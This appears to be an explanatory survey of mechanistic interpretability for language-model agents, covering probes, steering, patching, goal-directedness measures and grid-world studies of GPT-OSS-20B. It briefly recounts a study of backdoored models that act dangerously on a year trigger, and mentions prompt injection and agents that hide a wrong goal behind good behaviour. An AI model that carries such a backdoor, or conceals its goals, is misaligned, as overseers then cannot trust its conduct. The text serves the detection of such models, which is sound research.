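# Mechanistic interpretability of agentic behaviour in language models

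## Agents, transformers and what counts as evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers record the numbers inside a model while it runs, look for structure in them, and change them to see what happens. Most of their early successes with language models concerned single answers to fixed inputs, such as how a model retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Language models now also work as agents, which browse the web, edit files and run programs over many steps. This raises new questions about what happens inside the model when it pursues a goal, makes a plan, carries on after a failure or obeys one person over another.

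An agent's behaviour is often not enough to answer these questions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that keeps missing its target may lack the goal, or may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it. An agent with the wrong goal may also behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal. Examining the agent's internals could distinguish such cases if the evidence is strong enough.

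### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which developers call the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The model takes in text and generates more text. The harness prepares the input, carries out any action the output specifies, and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

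*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request into a prompt. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model generates more tokens, which form either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

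A simplified version of the notation in Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, makes the structure plain. At step t the model has a context cₜ and produces an action aₜ = π(cₜ), where π stands for the model's way of choosing. The environment returns an observation oₜ₊₁, and the next context is the old one with both added:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

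The full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run is a trajectory.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Requests are stateless, meaning that the next call doesn't depend on any record of the conversation kept by the server. The model's weights also stay fixed, so anything the agent carries from one step to the next, including its goal, has to be in the context. The context has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation approaches this limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step known as compaction. A badly chosen substitute can leave out details the agent will need later.

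Every item in a Codex prompt also carries a role, which marks how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The model receives all the items as one long sequence, with special tokens at the boundaries. The format doesn't force the model to treat a sentence from a web page differently from one typed by its user, so the model has to compute that difference.

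### From tokens to activations

The transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, begins by replacing each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the model that Aghzal and colleagues studied, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

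hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + FFNₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the vectors after layer l, Attn is the update from the attention heads, h′ₗ is the vectors after that update, and FFN is the update from the feed-forward layer. The equation omits a rescaling step, as does the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Because layers add to the stream, its final value is the starting vector plus every update, so a researcher can ask what each component contributed. Information written early can stay in the stream to the end, even if no later layer uses it.

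Attention heads move information between positions. From the vector at position t, a head computes a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ, each by multiplying with a matrix that training has fixed. It then compares the query with the keys at position t and all earlier positions s:

Aₜₛ = softmaxₛ(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, and softmax converts any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Two positions with scores of 2 and 0 would receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head uses these weights to sum the values vₛ, multiplies the sum by one more matrix and writes the result into the stream at t. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. In the original design they compute W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information, and feed-forward layers as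 often transforming it or retrieving facts.

A head in one layer can use information that a head in an earlier layer wrote to the stream. For example, a model should continue the sequence A B C A B with C. An early head copies each token's identity one position forward, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the final B, a later head attends to the position holding that information and makes C more likely as the next token. The two heads form an induction circuit, where a circuit is a set of components and connections that jointly produce a behaviour. In a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, this pair is enough to produce the behaviour.

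After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software samples one token, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. A thirty-token tool call takes thirty runs, and a long trajectory takes many thousands.

### Agentic properties and two senses of robustness

An agentic property describes behaviour over a trajectory. Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent's actions follow from pursuing a given goal, allowing for its abilities and beliefs. Persistence is continuing towards a goal despite failure, distraction or an instruction to stop. An agent plans if it determines something about its later actions before it reaches them, and it obeys the right person if it weighs instructions by their source. A single output is rarely enough to establish any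 of these properties. For example, a command to delete a file could serve the user's goal, reflect a misunderstanding of it, or carry out an instruction the agent found on a web page.

Robustness, keeping to the intended task under difficulty, covers two abilities. One is resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. The other is staying on task over a long run, which can be hard even when nobody interferes. Anthropic reports that a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, lists goal drift and over-persistence, meaning that the agent carries on despite contradicting evidence, among the failures that accumulate over a trajectory. An agent could ignore every planted instruction and still drift into a side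 problem by step 200, or stay on task for hours and then abandon it because of one line in an email, so a mechanism that explains one of these failures need not explain the other.

### Reading activations

The simplest instrument is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations h from many inputs, labels each according to whether some property holds, and fits a vector w and a number b so that

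p = σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 when the property holds and near 0 when it does not. The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The vector w picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

More elaborate probes replace w with a small neural network. They tend to score higher, but their scores are harder to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a powerful probe may learn the task itself from the examples. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may account for its success.

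A cheaper alternative needs no fitting beyond two averages. The difference-of-means direction is

u = mean(h when the property holds) − mean(h when it does not)

and the score of a new activation is u·h. Barez and colleagues recount how MacDiarmid and colleagues used it on models with a hidden trigger, which behaved normally when told that the year was 2023 and dangerously when told that it was 2024. The averages came from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or by no. Although these pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, the resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a deflationary reason for this. The trigger shifted the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two groups, so success with this one is weak evidence that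 it represents danger.

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three malicious web pages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The malicious page scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not reflect how common positive cases are, which matters for agents when attacks are rare. If an attack occurs in one step out of a thousand, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps will produce 9 detections and about 500 false alarms over 10,000 steps.

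Probes and averages require a researcher to know in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders search without labels. They respond to the discovery that single entries of an activation often react to several unrelated concepts, apparently because models pack more concepts into the stream than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder translates h into a much longer list c, most of whose entries are zero, and then back again:

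c = ReLU(E(h − d) + e), ĥ = Dc + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vectors e and d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁

The left-hand term penalises errors in reconstructing h. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in c, which favours explanations that use few entries. Researchers call each entry a feature and inspect what activates it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses that a readable feature may have no causal effect in the model. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which such features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing tasks. Other tools, such as the J-lens and natural language autoencoders, translate activations into words.

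### Changing activations

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations during a run:

h → h + αv

The magnitude of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. The vector may come from a probe, a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder. A very large α can break the model's output, so researchers also need to report what else changed and what a random vector of equal length did for the experiment to be convincing. To remove a direction w, a researcher subtracts the component of h along w, (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

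Activation patching takes its replacement values from a real run. The researcher runs the model on a clean input that produces the behaviour and on a corrupted input that does not, copies one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

P is the probability of the output in question. An effect of 1 means that the copied activation fully restored the behaviour, and 0 means that it restored none of it. Researchers can also patch along a single unit vector v, by adding (v·h_source − v·h_base) v to the base run's activation.

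### Information that a network stores and does not use

A small invented network shows how a coordinate can reveal the network's goal even though changing that coordinate doesn't affect its action. The network stores one of two goals in an activation with two coordinates, h = (h₁, h₂). The activation is (3, 1) for goal A and (−3, −1) for goal B. The output layer computes the probability of action A as σ(0·h₁ + 4·h₂), so h₁ has no effect on it.

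A probe on h₁ alone, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, classifies every case correctly and has an AUROC of 1. From the data, h₁ even looks like a better place to find the goal than h₂, because the two cases are six units apart on h₁ and only two on h₂, but steering leads to a different conclusion.

| State | h₁ | h₂ | Probe on h₁ reads | Probability of action A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 3 | 1 | A | 0.98 |
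| Goal B | −3 | −1 | B | 0.02 |
| Goal A, steered by −6 along h₁ | −3 | 1 | B | 0.98 |
| Goal A, steered by −2 along h₂ | 3 | −1 | A | 0.02 |

Changing h₁ from 3 to −3 reverses the probe's output but not the action. Changing h₂ reverses the action, but the probe still outputs goal A. Patching also shows that only h₂ affects the action, since copying h₁ from a run with goal A into a run with goal B has an effect of 0 and copying h₂ has an effect of 1. Subtracting the difference of means, (6, 2), from the goal A state changes the action, even though 90% of the vector's squared length lies along h₁. Successful steering along a direction therefore doesn't show which component of the direction changed the action.

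*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal values are i + j, k and the full sum, so for inputs 2, 3 and 4 they are 5, 4 and 9. Probes for i + j and for k succeed perfectly, even though only the full sum feeds the output.

The problem also occurs in trained language models, and the usual way of fitting a probe can make it worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a linear regression probe, a version that predicts a quantity instead of a yes or no, gives to each independent direction of variation in the activations:

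weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is an optional penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight because of a chance correlation. For example, a direction with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while a strong direction with covariance 1 and variance 2 gets 0.5. Setting λ/n to 0.1 reduces the spurious weight to about 0.01 and barely changes the strong direction's weight.

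Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. They replaced the component of one person's activation along a probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted birth decade moved towards the second person's. The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a penalised probe. But swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction left the squared error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while the penalised probe reduced it to 7.1. A direction that they optimised for the effect of the swap itself reduced it to 6.4.

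### Four grades of evidence

Evidence for claims about what happens inside an agent varies widely in strength, and it helps to sort it into four grades: decoding, transfer, intervention and prediction.

A property can be decoded if a researcher can read it from the model's activations. In the invented network, it can be decoded from both h₁ and h₂. Decoding does not establish that the model uses the information, but it is enough for some purposes, since an alarm can be useful without measuring the cause of the danger. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the model may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

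A decoder transfers if it still works in settings absent from its training data. Suppose one head in the invented network writes h₁ from the system prompt, another writes h₂ from the user's latest message, and the two sources specified the same goal in every training example. If a user then switches from goal A to goal B halfway through a conversation, the activation becomes (3, −1) and the agent takes action B, but the probe on h₁ still outputs A.

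Aghzal and colleagues found a comparable failure in a web agent. The agent was supposed to choose each action from a list of those available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted these errors before the agent responded, with an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out episodes. The probes became much less accurate when the list was changed from JSON (a notation for structured data) to a numbered list, so the direction had captured something about the layout as well as the error.

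Intervention means that changing the structure changes behaviour in the way the claim predicts. Barez and colleagues divide this into necessity, sufficiency and specificity. A component is necessary to the extent that performance falls when a researcher removes it, and sufficient to the extent that performance survives when the researcher replaces everything else with reference values. Specificity is the size of the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all behaviours tested. Real circuits seldom score well on all three measures, and by the survey's estimate they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

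The web agent passes part of this test. Steering along a probe direction at layer 17 corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, but the effect dropped sharply under the new list format, so a real causal effect can still be limited to narrow conditions. Null results also need care, because a model may keep several copies of the same information, and removing one can leave behaviour unchanged even though the model normally uses it. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map from an agent in a grid world, but patching a single layer at the kind of position where they had decoded it did not change the agent's moves. The map might be unused, like h₁, or the agent might draw on copies elsewhere.

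The most demanding kind of evidence is prediction, where the researcher understands the mechanism well enough to say how the model will behave in a situation nobody has tried. Someone who had traced both heads in the invented network could predict that a user's message will always override the system prompt, even when the system prompt should prevail. Barez and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with it than without it. Prediction is difficult for agents because most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and a trajectory contains thousands.

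## Goals and beliefs inside a navigating agent

A maze is convenient for studying an agent's goals because a researcher can compute the best move from every square and compare it with the move the agent makes. A wrong turn is still hard to interpret, since the agent may lack the goal, lack the skill to reach it, or, as Arghal and colleagues point out, have misunderstood its situation. Right turns are ambiguous too, because the same move can serve many goals.

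### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that an agent pursues a utility function U, compared with guessing at random. For one choice among n actions in situation s, it is

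MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·u(d′, s))

The average E runs over the agent's actual choices d, the sum runs over all available actions d′, and u(d, s) is the expected utility of action d. The formula for π_β describes an agent that pursues U imperfectly. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and picks better actions more reliably as β grows.

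Suppose a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time, and U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts the same 80% chance of running towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away gets the same score, because MEG measures how well U predicts behaviour, regardless of whether the agent acts to raise or lower U.

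The score also depends on which goals the researcher tests. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal agents for targets that covered between one and four squares. As the target grew, MEG for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its route better, and an observer who relied on fit alone would have picked the wrong goal.

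MEG doesn't separate a lack of skill from a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do so by comparing an agent's score with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_able] − E[R_random])

R is the agent's score, R_random is the score from random actions, and R_able is the score from the best policy within the agent's abilities. For example, suppose random actions build 15 cm towers and the agent is able to build 18 cm towers. If it builds 17 cm towers, its GD is 2/3. A more skilled agent might build 19 cm towers, but that doesn't affect this agent's GD.

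To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues divided tasks into parts and tested the models on each part. One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. They recorded how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. The models, all from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. As a result, most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

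This shortfall has more than one explanation, since GD measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal weakly, or trading it off against another goal, such as finishing quickly with a short answer, which developers often train models to do. The method also assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together, and that a short subtask needs less goal-directedness than a long task. Everitt and colleagues checked the first assumption in the logs and found that the models nearly always understood how the parts fit together.

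### Limits on predicting an agent from its behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer who has seen all of an agent's behaviour in training, including the outcomes, can remain uncertain about what it will do after the environment changes. This is true even of an ideal agent, which the paper assumes has an internal causal model of its environment, correctly predicts the effects of every action during training, and always takes the action that is best according to its model.

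In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models that match on every observation in training. They then suppose that patients start taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one value. Working through the two models gives these success rates:

| Internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | The system chooses |
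|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The observer has no way to tell which model the system has, and so can't predict its choice.

One of their theorems gives the exact condition for ruling out an action. In the simplest case, where success Y is 0 or 1 and the agent knows nothing else about the patient, the smallest advantage that the agent could see in action d over action d* is

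Δ_min = P_d(z, Y=1) − [P_d*(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d*(z)]

Here z is the value the change imposes, and P_d gives the probabilities in training when the agent takes action d. The observer cannot tell from training how patients whose blood pressure was not z would respond at z, so the formula treats all of them as failures for d and as successes for d*. The result is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. The observer can rule out an action only if one of these numbers is positive.

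Observing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. But if the agent learns that something has changed and the change isn't specified, past behaviour never rules out any action. The bounds also become useless if the agent pursues a hidden proxy whose relation to the measured goal is unknown. If the proxy is met in at least 90% of the cases where the measured goal is met, the example's bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to missing information about the mechanisms inside the agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network could reveal which variables its goals concern, although in 2024 they thought behavioural methods were more tractable.

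### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues combined the two approaches in a study of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with one token for each square, and chose to move up, down, left or right. Grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side, and wall density ranged from no walls to a maze with no loops. The study used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route required.

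The agent saw the whole grid at every step, so it didn't need to remember or explore. Arghal and colleagues chose this setting because hiding part of the grid caused failures that were hard to interpret. In partly hidden grids, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and moved towards known dead ends, and the larger GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked needlessly.

With full visibility, 97.3% of the agent's moves on 7×7 grids were optimal (on a shortest route), compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Wall density had a larger effect than grid size, with the share of optimal moves falling from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

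Arghal and colleagues used symmetry tests to check whether the agent relied on quirks such as a preference for moving right. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of grids for each change, they found no significant difference in success or accuracy. This is evidence against a simple directional habit, but it does not show what the agent's goal is, since an agent that sought some other object in the grid could pass the same tests.

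A second set of tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the route and the agent had to fetch the key first, it succeeded in every run. An agent trying only to reach the goal would make the same moves as one trying to collect keys and then reach the goal. To tell these two aims apart, Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected that key in 67.3% of runs, and its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

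These results show that something besides the stated goal influenced the agent's choices, but the source is unclear. The prompt explained how keys open doors and stressed that the agent must fetch the key before opening a door, so the instructions may have made the key seem useful. The 75% figure also needs to be compared with chance, because on an open grid about half of random moves would bring the agent closer to the key.

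### Decoding a map from the activations

To find out what the model represented about the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at three tokens just before it began reasoning and three just after it finished. They trained a probe to predict, from an activation h and the coordinates (x, y) of one square, whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. Running the probe on every square produced a decoded map.

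A probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% of squares correctly, with a maximum of 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe reached 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the map non-linearly. Their conference poster lists 39.1% as the linear probe's score on 15×15 grids and 31.6% as its score on 11×11 grids, but the gap between the two probes is large either way.

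The design of the probe offers a simpler explanation. A linear probe with these inputs gives each type of square a score of the form

w·h + a·x + b·y + k

The activation h and the coordinates contribute separate terms to the score, so moving one square to the right changes it by the same amount a in every grid. Such a probe therefore can't use a location stored in h to place the agent, even if h stores it linearly. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that a linear probe could recover the visible part of a 5×5 grid with very high accuracy. Their grids were smaller, but the result is a further reason to doubt that the encoding has to be non-linear.

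The decoded maps located the goal only approximately. On 15×15 grids, the probe found the goal's square 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct, which implies about twelve such labels per map. These labels clustered around the goal, and the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

After reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%. The probe's success at finding the agent fell from 85% to 55%, and at finding the goal from 83% to 56%, but its success at finding walls stayed at 68%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the general layout towards the next move. The information may also have moved to tokens they did not probe, including the written reasoning, which the model can use when choosing its move.

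### Testing whether mistaken maps explain mistaken moves

If an agent pursues a goal using a mistaken map, its wrong moves should make sense on that map. Arghal and colleagues therefore computed the optimal moves on both the true grid and the decoded map. Their recovery measure, the share of moves not optimal on the true grid that were optimal on the decoded map, averages 57.9% and ranges from 42.4% to 74.2% across the five grid sizes. They attribute a substantial fraction of the agent's failures to inaccurate or fuzzy representations of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

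The results for 7×7 grids show what this amounts to. Out of 1,000 moves, 973 were optimal on the true grid and 27 were not. Recovery was 48.3%, so about 13 of the 27 wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The paper also reports "agreement" of 91.5%, which it describes as the fraction of actions that are optimal under both policies. As a share of all 1,000 moves, that would be 915, but only 901 moves were optimal on the decoded map at all. As a share of the 973 truly optimal moves it gives 890, and the table then nearly adds up:

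| | Optimal on decoded map | Not optimal on decoded map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal on true grid | 890 | 83 | 973 |
| Not optimal on true grid | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| Total | 903 | 97 | 1,000 |

An appendix supports this reading, reporting that 86.6% of the moves that were not optimal on the decoded map were optimal on the true grid. The table gives 83 out of 97, or 85.6%. The two sources agree to within about four percentage points for the other grid sizes but differ by fifteen for the densest mazes, so any counts derived this way are approximate.

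If the agent were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid, but in the table 83 moves were optimal only on the true grid and 13 only on the decoded map. The same calculation for 15×15 grids gives roughly 170 and 128. The true grid predicted the agent's moves better at every size, though only barely at 15×15. In many of the cases where a move was optimal only on the true grid, the probe probably misread information that the model had right, and it may have done the same in some of the recovered cases.

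Arghal and colleagues reply that their method discards the uncertainty in the maps. It chooses one square for the agent and one for the goal, even when the probe gives similar probabilities to several neighbouring squares. On their poster, they keep the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions instead, and the decoded maps then account for more of the agent's moves. But extra positions also make a match easier. Ten candidates each for the agent and the goal allow up to a hundred combinations, and few moves will fail if a move counts whenever it fits any of them. In the paper, they decline to test the agent against every combination of squares labelled as agent and goal, calling this "a rather loose evaluation".

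Recovery should also be compared with chance. If the decoded maps were unrelated to the agent's choices, a wrong move would still match the map 25% of the time where the map has one optimal direction, and 50% of the time where it has two. Most squares in open grids have two optimal directions, while squares in mazes usually have one. Recovery likewise falls from 88.4% on the sparsest grids with walls to 37.4% in the densest mazes.

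But the real maps are much better than random ones. On 7×7 grids they conflicted with only 8.5% of the truly optimal moves, so unrelated errors in the map would probably recover fewer than 13 of the 27 wrong moves. A stronger objection is that some positions may be difficult for both the agent and the probe, so their errors would coincide without one causing the other. A fair baseline would require adding errors of the same size to the true grids at equally difficult positions and measuring how many wrong moves those maps recovered. The reverse statistic in the appendix does not provide this baseline.

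### Patching the agent's position and goal

To test for a causal connection, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was optimal in both grids of a pair, and the agent chose an optimal move in each. They then copied activations from one run into the other at the tokens for the whole grid, the tokens for the changed squares, or the positions where they had trained their probes. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone changed none of the 456 moves tested, while patching all layers at once always changed the move. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the agent's choice stayed the same in all 144 runs.

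Arghal and colleagues infer that the relevant information is spread across layers. This is plausible, because attention lets other positions copy information from the grid in early layers, before a patch at layer 15 takes effect. But the success of patching every layer is little evidence about the decoded map. Patching every layer at the changed squares is close to replacing the input with the other grid, so the move should change whether or not the model builds a map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* describes interventions that support a map-like representation, but in GPT-2 models trained on random walks through grids.

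### Correct information and wrong moves

Later work found many errors that a mistaken map would not explain. Luo and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen models in 5×5 grids where the agent saw only the adjacent squares and kept a record of earlier ones. They trained a linear probe to read the value of each possible move, defined by the remaining distance to the goal on the map revealed so far. GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move in 37.7% of situations, and the probe identified the best move in nearly all of these. In only 0.1% of situations did the model choose a good move when the probe's reading was wrong. The probe also did well where the agent had to go around an obstacle, so it was not just measuring straight-line distance.

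Luo and colleagues could read these values with a probe, but steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. They had more success with Natural Value Transport, which fits a matrix B so that B·δv approximates how activations change when the values of the available moves change by δv, for example when a square switches from free to blocked. The method then adds B·δv to the activations during a run. Combined with the probe, it raised the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B on a simulated shopping site from 0.358 to 0.452.

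Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a follow-up that shares some authors with the original grid-world study, returned to GPT-OSS-20B and a fully visible 9×9 grid with a key and a door. They measured how far each move fell short of the best move under the beliefs decoded from the model:

R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

Here a is the agent's move, g(s, a) is the value of the state that a leads to from s, and the averages weight each state s by its decoded probability. An R of zero means the agent chose the best move given the decoded beliefs. Across 3,194 decisions, R fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. The decoded beliefs, however, became less accurate. On states the probe had not seen in training, its best guess of the agent's square was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

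Moves can therefore become more consistent with the decoded beliefs while those beliefs get worse. The size of this gain in consistency is uncertain because Okcu and colleagues inferred g from the agent's own moves. Their fitted values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.2% after reasoning, so part of the fall in R could come from a better estimate of g. Their interventions suggest that the written reasoning strongly influences the move. When they transplanted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, the move tended to follow the transplanted text, whereas editing activations gave limited control.

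### Decoding several moves ahead

Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the agent's future route. They trained a small transformer on 3,000 trajectories to predict the next ten moves from the three activations recorded before or after reasoning. It had to predict all ten moves at once, because if it had predicted them one by one, it could have built a plausible route from its earlier predictions even if the agent had no plan.

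The decoder predicted the agent's next move correctly 40.3% of the time before the agent reasoned and 53.9% of the time afterwards. But the share of cases in which it predicted the first four moves all correctly fell from 13% to 9%, and for the first five moves it fell from 6% to 3%. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from longer plans towards the immediate move.

The paper's baseline is independent random guessing, which would get four moves right only 0.4% of the time. But routes through a grid often continue in a straight line. If the agent repeated its previous move 70% of the time, a decoder that guessed the first move at random and then repeated it would get all four right in 0.25 × 0.7³ = 8.6% of cases. The decoder's four layers could also compute part of a route from a rough map in the activations, even though the decoder predicts all the moves together.

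Arghal and colleagues' decoder also scored surprisingly low after reasoning, identifying the model's next move only about half the time. By then the model had in effect chosen that move. When Okcu and colleagues forced the same model to answer at the end of its reasoning, its choice matched its eventual move every time, and the preferred move had typically settled about halfway through. Since the decoder often missed a move the model had already chosen, its weaker results for later moves are poor evidence that reasoning erases a plan. Interventions on plans would be stronger evidence, and researchers have carried them out in other networks.

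## Plans formed before the action

An agent that plans has already decided something about a later step and chooses its current action to fit. Predicting later steps from activations, as the decoder for the grid agent's route was meant to do, isn't enough to show that an agent plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

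Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling a representation a plan. It must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming Austin. But the next word would probably be "is" either way, so the representation doesn't meet the second condition.

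In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) add that game-playing agents must evaluate their plans by predicting the consequences. Apart from evaluation, the two definitions suggest the same test: whether the network represents a future step, whether that representation shapes the steps before it, and whether editing it changes what the network does.

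### A maze network with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that moved through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

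About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that marked the position of the cheese. They then chose a position in one of these channels and set the number there, one of 32,768 in that layer, to a large positive value. The network often went to the matching place in the maze instead of to the cheese. As a control, they replaced all 11 channels with values from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at a fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

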